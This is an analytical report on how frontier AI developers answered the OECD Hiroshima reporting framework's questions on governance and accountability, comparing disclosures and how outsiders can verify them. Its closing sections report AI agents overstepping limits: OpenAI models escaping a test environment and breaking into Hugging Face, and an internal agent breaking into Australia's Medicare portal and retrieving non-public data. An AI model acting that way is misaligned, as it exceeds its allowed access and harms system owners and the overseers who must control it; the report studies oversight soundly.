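Microsoft wrote more about responsibility than the other developers did, but put most of it under the wrong question. Its answer to 4a is instead a history of its policies. Microsoft drafted its AI principles in 2016, developed a Responsible AI Standard (its internal rules for building AI systems) in 2019, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and published a Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. The answer mentions no one responsible for anything except unnamed "cross-functional working groups" that prepared for new regulation.

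The people are in the answer to 4b, which asks about staff training. From the bottom up, Microsoft's structure works like this:

1. Lead "champions" for responsible AI in each division help keep teams informed and make sure they follow the company's policies.
2. A division lead runs the processes and keeps a corporate vice-president informed.
3. The vice-president is the "accountable executive" who oversees whether that part of the company follows the policies.
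4. The vice-presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead it.
5. The company regularly reports progress to the board through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, and asks for guidance.

Alongside this chain, an Office of Responsible AI advises teams, defines roles and runs the reviews of sensitive projects. Microsoft says its wider responsible AI community has over 540 employees, more than half of whom work on responsible AI full-time. It says adherence to its principles "starts with" chief executive Satya Nadella, but does not give him a specific task.

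Of the five, Microsoft came closest to an accountability disclosure. Readers know that a vice-president should answer for a division that ignores the company's AI policies. They also know that a council led by two named executives supervises the vice-presidents. But the vice-presidents sit on that council, so to some extent they supervise themselves. This is normal for a management committee and gives the council members with real authority, but it is not independent oversight. Microsoft also does not say what happens to a vice-president whose division breaks the rules.

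Microsoft's directors seem to have a weaker role than OpenAI's. Microsoft's committee hears about progress and offers guidance, while OpenAI's oversees decisions. The difference may only be one of wording, because neither company says whether its directors see test results or have to approve anything.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies programme is the main part of its governance structure for decisions about particular products. It covers systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Employees submitted 396 cases in 2024, 77% of which involved generative AI. Specialists advise the product team on each case and set requirements, which often go beyond the company's standard rules.

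Microsoft gives two examples. One is Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports. During the review, the product team identified a serious risk that the draft would not match the radiologist's findings. It developed a way to measure such discrepancies, left the feature off by default, and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. The other is Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Microsoft's assistant. The reviewers coordinated adversarial testing, and the product team added a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the available voices, so that the system cannot easily imitate a real person.

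These are the five reports' most detailed accounts of a review changing a product. Still, Microsoft chose the examples, and both products went ahead. Microsoft does not say how many of the 396 cases ended in a refusal or a delay, or who would prevail if a product team rejected a requirement. The examples could fit a review programme that reduces risk well enough to approve every product, or one that is unable to block any.

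The report is vaguer about the company's most capable models. Under 1a, Microsoft says that models with a high or critical risk rating go through further review, and that it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. This is a strong commitment, but the report identifies the decision-maker only as "we", so readers cannot tell whether the council, Nadella, the board or someone else would decide to pause.

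Three details elsewhere in the report are relevant to accountability:

- Staff present a review of each incident to "key executive leaders", and a dedicated team tracks the short- and medium-term repairs until they are complete (4d).
- Employees can raise concerns in several ways, including anonymously (1e). The form did not ask about this. Microsoft does not say how it protects employees who use their own names.
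- An AI Red Team, whose job is to find weaknesses by attacking systems, is independent of the product teams and tests high-risk models and products (1c). Product teams generally test everything else themselves, and Microsoft reviews their work before launch.

Microsoft's long report mentions outside assessments of the company's security and of the management system for two of its Copilot products, but it does not mention internal audit.

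### Google

Google answered question 4a mostly by listing documents: its AI Principles, its Frontier Safety Framework, its policies on harms such as self-harm, its security framework, and other policies on design and prohibited uses. It says it applies them through launch requirements, "leadership reviews" and post-launch requirements, but does not identify the leaders.

Its one example is the Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The council reviews early ethics and safety assessments of new model capabilities and gives feedback during development. It later reviews further evaluation results, and its "decisions inform releases".

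The word "inform" does not make clear whether a model needs the council's approval. If approval were required, Google could have said so in fewer words. It may be required and the drafting just cautious, or the council may be one of several groups consulted before somebody more senior decides. Google uses the same word under 1c, where test results help "inform launch decisions", and there it cannot mean the power to veto.

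The extent of the council's authority is also unclear. The council belongs to Google DeepMind, and Google presents it as an example, so other parts of the company may have similar bodies that are not in the report. Google does not say who sits on the council or who it reports to.

But the timing of the council's work is a good sign. A committee that gives feedback during development can ask for changes while they are still easy to make, whereas one that first sees a model the week before launch will be under great pressure to approve it. Of the five companies, Google says most clearly that a governance body is involved both during development and before launch.

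Google also describes part of what could be an escalation path. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, it runs "early warning evaluations" on its most capable models, with an alert threshold that flags when a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. This is better than relying on someone's judgment that a result looks worrying. But Google does not say who gets the alert, what they must do, or how soon. Under 1f, it says that the results of outside evaluations go to the internal team and "governance groups", but it describes this as periodic reporting.

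Under 2g, Google says its security teams carry out routine evaluations and audits, sometimes with outside experts. The same teams review security plans and advise engineers on their projects, so this is not internal audit in the usual sense.

Google says in its answer to question 4d, on incident records, that it invests in tools and central repositories that trace where its models and data came from, to promote "transparency and accountability". These records would help investigators work out which data caused a fault, but not who should be held responsible for releasing the model.

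Google does not mention its board or an officer responsible for AI risk. It mentions its chief executive only in section 7 of its report, on the benefits of AI, where it says he has spoken publicly about AI and the UN's development goals. OpenAI also mentions its chief executive only in that section of its report.

### Amazon

Amazon's report mainly concerns Nova, its family of AI models. Its answer to question 4a mainly describes a "dedicated Responsible AI Governance team", which works with other responsible AI teams to keep policies consistent and up to date and to promote compliance. These teams write requirements for the "builder teams" that develop products and assess the builders' progress against them. Amazon says it updates policies in response to advances in technology, new risks and changes in best practice, but gives no schedule.

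This division of labour is sensible because the people who build a product do not make the final decision on whether it meets the requirements. But its value depends on details Amazon leaves out, including who heads the central team, where it sits in the company, and what happens when a builder team falls short. If a builder team and the responsible AI team next to it report to the same manager, and that manager has a launch date to meet, the assessment may not count for much.

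The answer contains nothing about releases. Amazon says under 1a that it evaluates Nova models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities and puts safeguards in place before it deploys any model that reaches one. The report does not identify who decides whether a model has reached a threshold or whether the safeguards are good enough.

Amazon discloses much more about its outside testers than about who is responsible internally. For its Nova Premier model, it names Nemesys Insights, which assessed risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and METR, a non-profit that tested the model's ability to automate AI research. It does not name the people at Amazon who read the results and approved the release. OpenAI also names outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, and says more than 100 external testers worked on its GPT-4o model, but it does not name any member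 of its own advisory group.

The form's questions partly explain this, but a company also takes little risk in naming a respected evaluator, whereas naming the executive who approved a model gives people someone to blame.

Amazon says under 4d that its incident procedures include "triage and escalation", but it does not say which incidents are escalated or to whom. It does not mention a board, a named officer or internal audit anywhere in its report. In many answers on risk and security, Amazon refers readers to its Frontier Model Safety Framework, but it does not do so under 4a, so anyone looking for its governance structure would have no particular reason to check the framework.

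### Anthropic

Anthropic answered 33 of the 39 questions with little more than a pointer to another document, usually a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. Section 4 has more original text than most of Anthropic's report, but little of it is about responsibility.

| Question | What Anthropic wrote in the report | Where it sent readers |
|---|---|---|
| 4a, governance | Its legal status supports its mission | Responsible Scaling Policy section of the hub |
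| 4b, training | A full answer | Nowhere |
| 4c, communicating policies | Nothing further | Responsible Scaling Policy section, and the policy itself |
| 4d, incident records | Nothing further | Section on monitoring after deployment |
| 4e, sharing risk information | Nothing further | Section on information sharing |
| 4f, sharing incident information | It has signed an industry agreement on sharing information about threats | Section on information sharing |
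| 4g, sharing research | Nothing further | Sections on information sharing and public awareness |
| 4h, standards | Nothing further | Two sections of the hub, and a page on compliance and security certificates |

One of the eight answers is therefore complete in the report, two combine text with pointers, and five only point elsewhere.

Anthropic's complete answer to 4b is that all staff receive security and privacy training and must acknowledge the relevant policies when they join and every year after. New employees also learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, and everyone hears about updates at company-wide meetings. This is a good answer to the question, and it means that every Anthropic employee should know how the policy works, but readers of the report learn almost nothing about it.

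In answer to question 4a, Anthropic says that being a public benefit corporation aligns its corporate governance with its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which its directors must weigh against shareholders' financial interests. This gives directors legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit. But the company's legal status does not show who reviews a model, approves its release or reports to the directors, and Anthropic does not mention the directors.

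For the rest, readers have to follow the links. In section 4 of the report as the OECD first published it, Anthropic (2025) referred to the hub seven times and linked every reference to the same web page. To find out who is responsible for risk, readers had to open that page, find the section on the Responsible Scaling Policy, and follow another link to the policy.

At the time, that policy was version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which had taken effect two weeks before the company submitted its report. In it, Anthropic commits not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it has measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. The policy is therefore the obvious place to check who makes the decisions.

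However, a linked policy can change after a report is published. Anthropic's page on the Responsible Scaling Policy lists six versions later than version 2.1, the most recent effective from 8 July 2026. The company keeps version 2.1 available, but the 2025 report does not give its number. The page now also links to a separate policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and preventing retaliation against those who report them. The 2025 report does not cover this kind of whistleblowing, which is directly relevant to accountability.

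The strangest omission is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's most unusual governance arrangement. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's description of the trust as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic. The trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years. Because management answers to the board, this power would give the trustees real influence over how the company handles risk. The trust would have been a much stronger answer to 4a than the company's legal status.

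Anthropic's own text in the report never mentions a board, a trust or an officer responsible for risk. Someone who read only that text would know less about responsibility at Anthropic than at any of the other four companies, although Anthropic has published a good deal on the subject elsewhere.

### The five companies side by side

The table below covers only what the companies wrote in their 2025 reports. "Stated" means the item appears in the text, even briefly. "Linked only" means the company answered question 4a by linking to another document and did not mention the item in the report. "Not mentioned" covers everything else. A deciding body is one that takes part in decisions on releasing models or products, whether or not it has the final say. An officer counts as named if the report gives a name or a specific title.

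| Company | Board oversight | Named officer | Deciding body | Escalation path | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stated | Not mentioned | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Anthropic | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only |
| Google | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Stated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Not mentioned |
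| Amazon | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Stated | Not mentioned |

"Not mentioned" means only that a company's report leaves something out; the company may still have it. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have boards, which may spend a lot of time on AI risk, but the reports do not show whether they do. Similarly, Google and Microsoft probably conduct internal audits of at least part of their AI work, although neither mentions doing so. Both say that some of their products are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that requires internal audits.

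Similarly, Anthropic's row shows where the company referred its readers and does not mean that the Responsible Scaling Policy covers all five items. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also cite their frontier safety frameworks, which may fill some of the gaps in their rows. Those gaps are marked "not mentioned" because the companies answered 4a directly and did not refer readers to the frameworks for the rest.

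A company can also earn a "Stated" mark with very little detail. Amazon and Microsoft get the same mark for escalation, though Amazon wrote three words about it and Microsoft described who is told about incidents and who tracks the repairs. Counting the marks in each row is therefore a poor way to rank the companies.

### The developers that did not report

Meta and Mistral AI, which helped to shape the form, are missing from the table because neither reported in 2025. xAI, which was not on the OECD's task force, did not report either. None of the three had appeared on the OECD's public list by the end of November 2026.

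A company can have good governance without reporting, but the absence of Meta and Mistral AI leaves a gap because in 2025 both were best known for models whose weights anyone could download. If something goes wrong with a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it or add a filter, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. The decision to release the weights is therefore the last point at which the company has full control, so it matters even more who makes it. Microsoft, which also releases downloadable models in its Phi family, did submit a report but does not say in it who approves them.

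Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are absent as well, probably because the OECD's rules on location made them ineligible.

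## How far can the developers' answers be compared?

One aim of the framework was comparability, according to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, the website's original home page.

Two answers are comparable if both companies understood the question the same way, described the same kind of subject (a company or a model), covered the same period and went into similar detail. The first-round reports do not reliably meet any of these conditions. Readers can still learn something by putting the five frontier developers' answers to one question side by side, but a total score would depend heavily on the rules for counting.

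### Did companies understand the questions in the same way?

Question 1a asks how an organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Naohiro Furukawa of ABEJA, one of the Japanese AI companies that reported, found the term "unreasonable risk" hard to interpret, although he had been solely responsible for the company's AI governance since 2020. He said this at a University of Tokyo event in November 2025, which Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) summarises.

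The frontier developers answered the question differently. OpenAI described a scorecard for severe risks and a separate company-wide process that includes risks to its own reputation. Google described a map of risks to safety, privacy and security, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but did not say which risks it considers unreasonable. Anthropic referred readers to its Transparency Hub. Readers cannot tell from these answers whether one company tolerates more risk than another.

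Ordinary words also make the answers harder to compare. Ema and colleagues found that organisations used "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses, and planned to offer them a glossary.

Developers can give the same answer but have different practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all answered "yes" to question 1d, on whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. Only Google explained its answer, in the comments at the end of the section. It collects user feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and has an agreement with other developers to share information about threats. OpenAI and Anthropic may have meant something quite different by "yes".

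### Company or model?

Bogen and colleagues report that 13 of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Some organisations wrote as developers of AI and others as deployers.

The frontier developers' reports also differ in scope. Amazon wrote mainly about its Nova models, while Microsoft wrote about the whole company. Google switched between narrower and broader scopes. Under 1c, it describes tests of its frontier models and then tests of its applications. Its remark that test results help "inform launch decisions" comes in the passage on applications, so someone who compares it with OpenAI's review of "significant launches" may be comparing an app launch with a model launch.

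Whether a company reports on one family of models or on all its products affects what it is likely to say about governance. A team writing about a family of models has good reason to describe tests and safeguards, and less reason to mention the board. This may be part of why Amazon, which wrote about Nova, did not mention its board. Microsoft could report 396 sensitive cases because it described reviews across all its products. Amazon may have a similar process that did not seem relevant to a report on Nova.

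### Which period do the reports cover?

The PDFs of the reports by Anthropic (2025) and Google (2025) are dated 22 April 2025 and give the reporting period as "2025". The OECD's current web pages date the reports 15 and 18 April and give the period as "Q2 2025". Neither period makes sense for a report from mid-April, when most of either period was still to come.

The companies did not keep to either period. Microsoft's 396 cases are from 2024, and OpenAI's main example of outside testing is GPT-4o, which it launched that year.

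Amazon reported six months after the other four developers. By then, Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and the web page that most of its answers relied on. Comparing the two reports therefore means comparing Amazon in October with Anthropic in April, a long gap in an industry that releases new models every few months.

### Why the length of a report says little

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and half of them had 17 or fewer. Among the frontier developers, Anthropic wrote the shortest, at 10 pages, and Microsoft the longest, at 60. It is tempting to read these figures as a measure of openness, but the rest of Bogen and colleagues' table shows why that would be a mistake:

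- TELUS Digital wrote the second-longest report, at 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable.
- MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, one fewer than Amazon.
- Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea wrote 14 pages, four more than Anthropic.

The page counts also include a lot besides answers. The PDFs reprint every question, and some questions in Anthropic's report are several times as long as their answers. The first of Google's 28 pages has only a heading, dates and links.

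Some developers repeat text in their answers to different questions. OpenAI's answers to 1b, on identifying risks, and 2d, on data quality and bias, share a long passage almost word for word. Google's answers to 1c and 1e list four risks in an identical sentence.

About a third of the organisations linked heavily to outside pages. Bogen and colleagues found that some used links to add detail to a full answer, while others used them in place of one. Large companies tended to link more because they had already published more, while smaller ones tended to write out their answers. A short report may therefore come from a company that has published hundreds of pages elsewhere.

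References back to a company's own earlier answers also save space, but they can send readers to the wrong place. Under 1f, for example, Google refers to its answer to 1d for its agreement with other developers, but that answer is just "yes". The agreement is in the comments several questions later.

Readers can still learn something from comparing answers directly, even when they can't rank the companies. Question 2c covers when and how testing takes place in secure environments. OpenAI lists three situations, such as tests of unreleased models. Google writes that testing takes place in "appropriately secured environments" and that its frontier models stay within its own infrastructure. Anthropic points to a section of its hub, where Anthropic (2024) describes controls on who can access a model and how it limits the data stored during outside tests. All three answers are informative, but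 OpenAI mostly explains when, Google where and Anthropic how, so it would be hard to say which company has the most secure testing.

### A worked example: did Anthropic disclose an officer responsible for risk?

This looks like a simple yes-or-no question, but the answer depends on which documents count.

Anthropic's own text in the report does not mention a member of staff responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, and neither does the archived copy of the hub that best matches the report. But the hub refers readers to the Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.1, in force in April 2025, Anthropic commits to having such a person, called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

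The officer approves decisions on training and releasing models, handles employees' reports that the company has broken the policy, and must promptly tell the board about serious breaches. After a model's safety tests, the officer and the chief executive decide together whether the model's capabilities are far enough below Anthropic's danger thresholds, and settle any questions about release. Before going ahead, they must share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

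The policy gives the officer's title but no name. An October 2024 announcement, reposted online as *Anthropic’s updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, named the officer as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer.

| What counts as part of the report | Did Anthropic disclose a responsible officer? |
|---|---|
| The report's own text | No |
| Also the hub page it links to | No |
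| Also the policy that the hub refers to | Yes, by title |
| Also the announcement of the policy | Yes, by name |

The first row suits a study of what Anthropic disclosed through the framework. The last row is more useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know who was responsible.

The choice can change the order of the companies. Of the five items in the previous section's table, OpenAI and Microsoft stated four each in their reports, Google and Amazon one each, and Anthropic none. If version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy is also counted, the company has at least four and moves from last place to a tie for first. It also becomes the most specific of the five on who decides whether to release a model, which none of the companies made clear in their reports.

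A fair comparison would have to count the other companies' policies too. Google's and Amazon's scores could rise the most. Counting OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would add detail to the company's answers but do less to raise its score, because the framework mainly adds the name and powers of an advisory group that OpenAI's report already describes.

There is also no obvious place to stop following links. NTT's answer on governance mentions no officer, but Muneki Nemoto of NTT said at the Tokyo event that the company had created the post of Chief AI Officer in 2024, with AI risk management among its main duties. Readers who count only the answer would miss this post, but if they counted everything a company had said in public, they would no longer be comparing reports.

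The most practical approach is to record the text of each answer separately from the documents it links to, and to note each document's version and date. Bogen and colleagues recommend asking companies to answer inside the form, even if they have to copy and paste from their own websites, which would reduce the need for separate records.

### What happens when a linked page changes?

Anthropic's policy was not the only linked document to change after April 2025. The hub page did too.

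The archived hub page is probably close to what readers saw in April 2025, because its section titles match the ones in the report. Its "last updated" date is 19 November 2024, but it mentions a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so the company must have edited the page without changing the date. The archived version contains nothing about the board, the trust or how employees can raise concerns.

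By 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) had added three channels for employees to report safety concerns, one of them anonymous. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added a section on corporate governance, covering the trust and its power over the board. The company also wrote that it shares its regular risk reports with both.

The link in the 2025 report leads to this newer page. If linked pages count as part of the report, it disclosed nothing about the board when Anthropic submitted it but discloses something now, although its text has not changed. Two careful researchers who checked the report a year apart could therefore record opposite results.

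The links can also lead to the wrong version of a document. In August 2025, one section of the hub linked to version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, although Anthropic had replaced it with version 2.1 in March and version 2.2 in May. This would not affect the worked example, because the post of Responsible Scaling Officer already existed under version 2.0.

Sometimes the linked page never contained the answer. Part of question 2g is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Anthropic referred readers to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", but the archived version mentions insiders only in the title. The company has since removed "Insider Threat" from the title.

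Outsiders can reconstruct these changes only because Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy and archived copies of the hub for each half-year, and it deserves credit for that. Without such archives, a report that relies on links may become impossible to interpret within a year or two.

### Should anyone rank the reports?

In June 2025, Ema and colleagues tested the idea of scoring the reports by presenting a set of criteria and a sample ranking at a meeting at the University of Tokyo. The audience included most of the people they had interviewed at reporting companies, along with government officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly. The published account does not identify them because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous.

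The researchers then came down against simple rankings themselves, for three main reasons:

- **Incentives.** Reporting is voluntary, and a company that expects a low score can stop reporting.
- **Goodhart's law.** This is the idea that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. Companies might improve their scores without becoming more transparent.
- **Context.** A single scale would ignore differences between industries and cultures.

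Ema and colleagues still think that someone should verify the information, but suggest that outside audits might work better as a separate exercise.

Bogen and colleagues argue for more comparability, though not for a ranking. A company with strong practices gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot distinguish it from one with weak practices. But companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. Bogen and colleagues would like readers to be able to filter the reports by topic and by the type and size of organisation. They also suggest that civil society groups recognise companies with good reporting and robust governance.

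Goodhart's law is the most convincing objection, because points would be easy to earn. In the previous section's table, three words on escalation were enough for a mark. If customers started choosing suppliers by such a table, every company would add a few words on each item, and the table would soon be useless.

The point about incentives is weaker. Whoever compiled a ranking could list non-reporting companies at the bottom, which would address the unfairness of ranking only those that report while Meta and xAI avoid a bad score by not reporting. The people most worried about a low score are also not neutral judges of whether to score companies.

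A more modest alternative would be to print the five frontier developers' answers to one question, such as who can stop a release, side by side without scoring them. A company would find it much harder to improve its position with a vague phrase, because readers would see the phrase.

### Did flexibility bring in more organisations?

Supporters of the open form argue that a stricter one would have kept some organisations out. At the Tokyo event, Ema said that organisations could write "not applicable" or describe plans for areas they had not yet addressed. In her view, they should report even if their systems are incomplete, and use the reports to show yearly improvement.

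A stricter form could plausibly have deterred small organisations and companies that do not train models. Nobody knows how many would have stayed away, because the OECD did not offer a stricter public form alongside the open one. Other factors also influenced participation. Furukawa said that an invitation from Ema was a key reason ABEJA took part.

Flexibility can also discourage organisations from reporting. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that it takes time to decide what to include and how to present it, and that smaller companies may lack the staff or policy knowledge. A short list of precise questions could be easier for them than 39 broad ones.

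The open form mainly helps organisations such as a school or a small consultancy, while the loss of comparability matters most for the frontier developers, whose models carry the greatest risks. All five of these developers have the staff to answer detailed questions about who approves a release. Bogen and colleagues therefore recommend separate guidance for organisations of different sizes and roles, a mix of structured and open questions, and possibly a lighter form for those that would struggle with the full one. This seems better than asking the same vague question of organisations as different in size as Microsoft and a nine-person firm.

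A team in Japan led by Ema's group has tried to make the existing form easier to answer by writing a handbook and a worksheet with template answers, based partly on reports that companies had submitted. The templates should help newcomers understand the questions, and they may make reports look more alike. But if two companies adapt the same template sentence about their "AI governance committee", readers will still need to find out whether either committee can stop a release.

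## Can anyone outside the companies check the answers?

Outsiders can check a few of the frontier developers' governance statements, mostly with evidence from outside the framework, such as court testimony, external evaluations and incident records. The OECD does not check the statements itself. The FAQ of its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that the "Secretariat will not assess or verify the substance of submissions."

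### What happens if an answer is wrong?

That leaves the organisation's own confirmation that its report is accurate. The confirmation covers only what the organisation knew when it submitted the report, so an honest mistake or a change of practice a week later would not breach it. The OECD's FAQ does not specify who has to give the confirmation, so a junior policy officer could confirm a statement about the board.

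The OECD can remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand page if its conduct turns out not to match its report. The Secretariat does not look for mismatches, so someone else has to notice them. Employees, journalists and regulators are the most likely to do so, but the FAQ contains no complaints procedure. The FAQ also does not explain how the OECD would investigate, whether the company could respond, or how anyone would get a published report corrected. It is unclear whether the OECD would also take down the published report of an organisation it removed from the brand page.

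### What makes a statement checkable?

A hypothetical answer such as "Senior leaders review high-risk models before release" would be hard to disprove, because almost any meeting could count as a review and the company decides which models are high-risk.

Suppose the company had written: "On 3 March, our release committee, chaired by the chief scientist, refused to release Model B because it failed two of 14 security tests. Our June risk report summarises the minutes and names the outside auditor that has read them in full."

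Nearly every detail in the second answer gives an outsider something to check. A court or a parliament can question the members of a named committee. Outsiders can compare the date with the launch date, and the risk report with its later versions. The number of failed tests could turn out to be wrong. The auditor has its own reputation to protect and could object if the company misrepresented the audit findings.

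Few of the 2025 answers had this kind of detail. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described their safety tests but rarely included figures, such as error rates, that would help readers judge how well the tests worked. They also found that organisations blurred current practices and plans. This makes an answer even harder to disprove, because a company that turns out to have no help desk can say it was describing a plan.

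Among the frontier developers, Microsoft gave the answers that outsiders could check most easily, including a count of sensitive cases, the names of executives and two product examples. Google's reference to "leadership reviews" is close to the first invented answer.

### Has OpenAI's board committee ever stopped anything?

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its board's Safety and Security Committee "has oversight of the Company's risk management decisions". The best outside evidence for this comes from court proceedings.

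Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that management had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers OpenAI's later restructuring a major loss for the public, quotes the testimony.

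This is much stronger evidence than anything in OpenAI's report, because a named person testified in court, gave a number and described the committee using its power. It still does not quite confirm the 2025 statement. The group found no public details of when or why the committee acted, so both delays could have come after April 2025.

The committee arrangement described in the 2025 report ended about six months later, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the business. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require the company to reduce risks or halt a release. On paper, the new arrangement is stronger than the one in the report.

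Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources to use these powers. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The group concedes that much of the relevant information is not public, so such staff may exist. It is also unknown whether the committee heard about a series of earlier problems before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

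### What does an ISO certificate confirm?

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is a useful kind of evidence because an outside body has to issue it.

Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it has achieved the standard, and describes such certifications as "independent validation" of its risk frameworks. Its statement leaves out details a reader would need to check this: who issued the certificate, when, and which products and activities it covers. The coverage matters most, because readers would learn little from a business product's certificate about how the company decides to train its next model.

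Even a certificate that covers the whole company is evidence only that the company's policies, assigned roles and internal audits meet the standard, not that a particular release was a good idea or that the right person approved it.

In its 2025 answer, OpenAI listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards with which its risk management programmes "align", but added that the standard was "currently under review for future alignment". Someone who skimmed the list could wrongly conclude that OpenAI already met the standard.

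### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic states on its hub that it publishes regular Risk Reports, shares them with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and submits them to independent review. Outsiders can confirm the independent review because a reviewer has published its findings.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the August 2026 report's section on the risks of AI that automates AI research. The evaluator's staff read a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

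METR was able to publish a judgment that differed from the company's on a question that matters for safety. This is reassuring about the review, since a reviewer that always agreed with the company would be of little use to outsiders, but it is not reassuring about the threshold.

METR carried out the review as part of a wider assessment. Anthropic had announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says these evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

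The public still sees only part of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

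Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the detail. That is normal for an audit, since readers of a company's audited accounts do not see the invoices. Trusting METR is a large improvement on trusting the company alone.

METR was assessing risk and the pace of research, so its findings do not establish whether Anthropic's directors read the Risk Report or who decided to go ahead with the models. Anyone reviewing governance would need to see minutes and approvals as well as test results.

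### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia allows a more direct test of what OpenAI told the OECD.

In its 2025 report, OpenAI said in answer to question 4f that it shares information about AI incidents "when appropriate". It said it does this by contacting stakeholders such as business customers, partners and researchers directly, making disclosures required by law, and posting publicly about incidents with a broader impact. In answer to 4e, it mentioned coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities, which usually means telling whoever runs a faulty system about the flaw before telling the public.

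In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are in Australian time, except the date of the apology, which is the one OpenAI gave.

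| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, find the email | 84 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 101 |

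The government caused some of the later delay. The email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. But OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the incident before it told anyone in Australia.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post summarising press coverage and OpenAI's own account, OpenAI said it waited to share its findings because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

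*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that it "should have handled our response better". By then it had identified four affected agencies, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on 6 October that it had botched its handling of the incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers that day.

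Yet very little of this contradicts the 2025 report. OpenAI documented the incident, told the affected agency directly, described the flaw, offered to brief the agency's security team and eventually published a post. The report sets no deadline for any of these steps, and "when appropriate" leaves the timing to OpenAI, so the company could apologise to a country for how it disclosed an incident without having broken any commitment in the report.

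A more precise answer would have produced a clear result. Suppose OpenAI had written, "If one of our models enters someone else's system without permission, we tell the owner within three days of confirming it." If the incident was confirmed by 12 August, OpenAI would have missed that deadline by almost four weeks.

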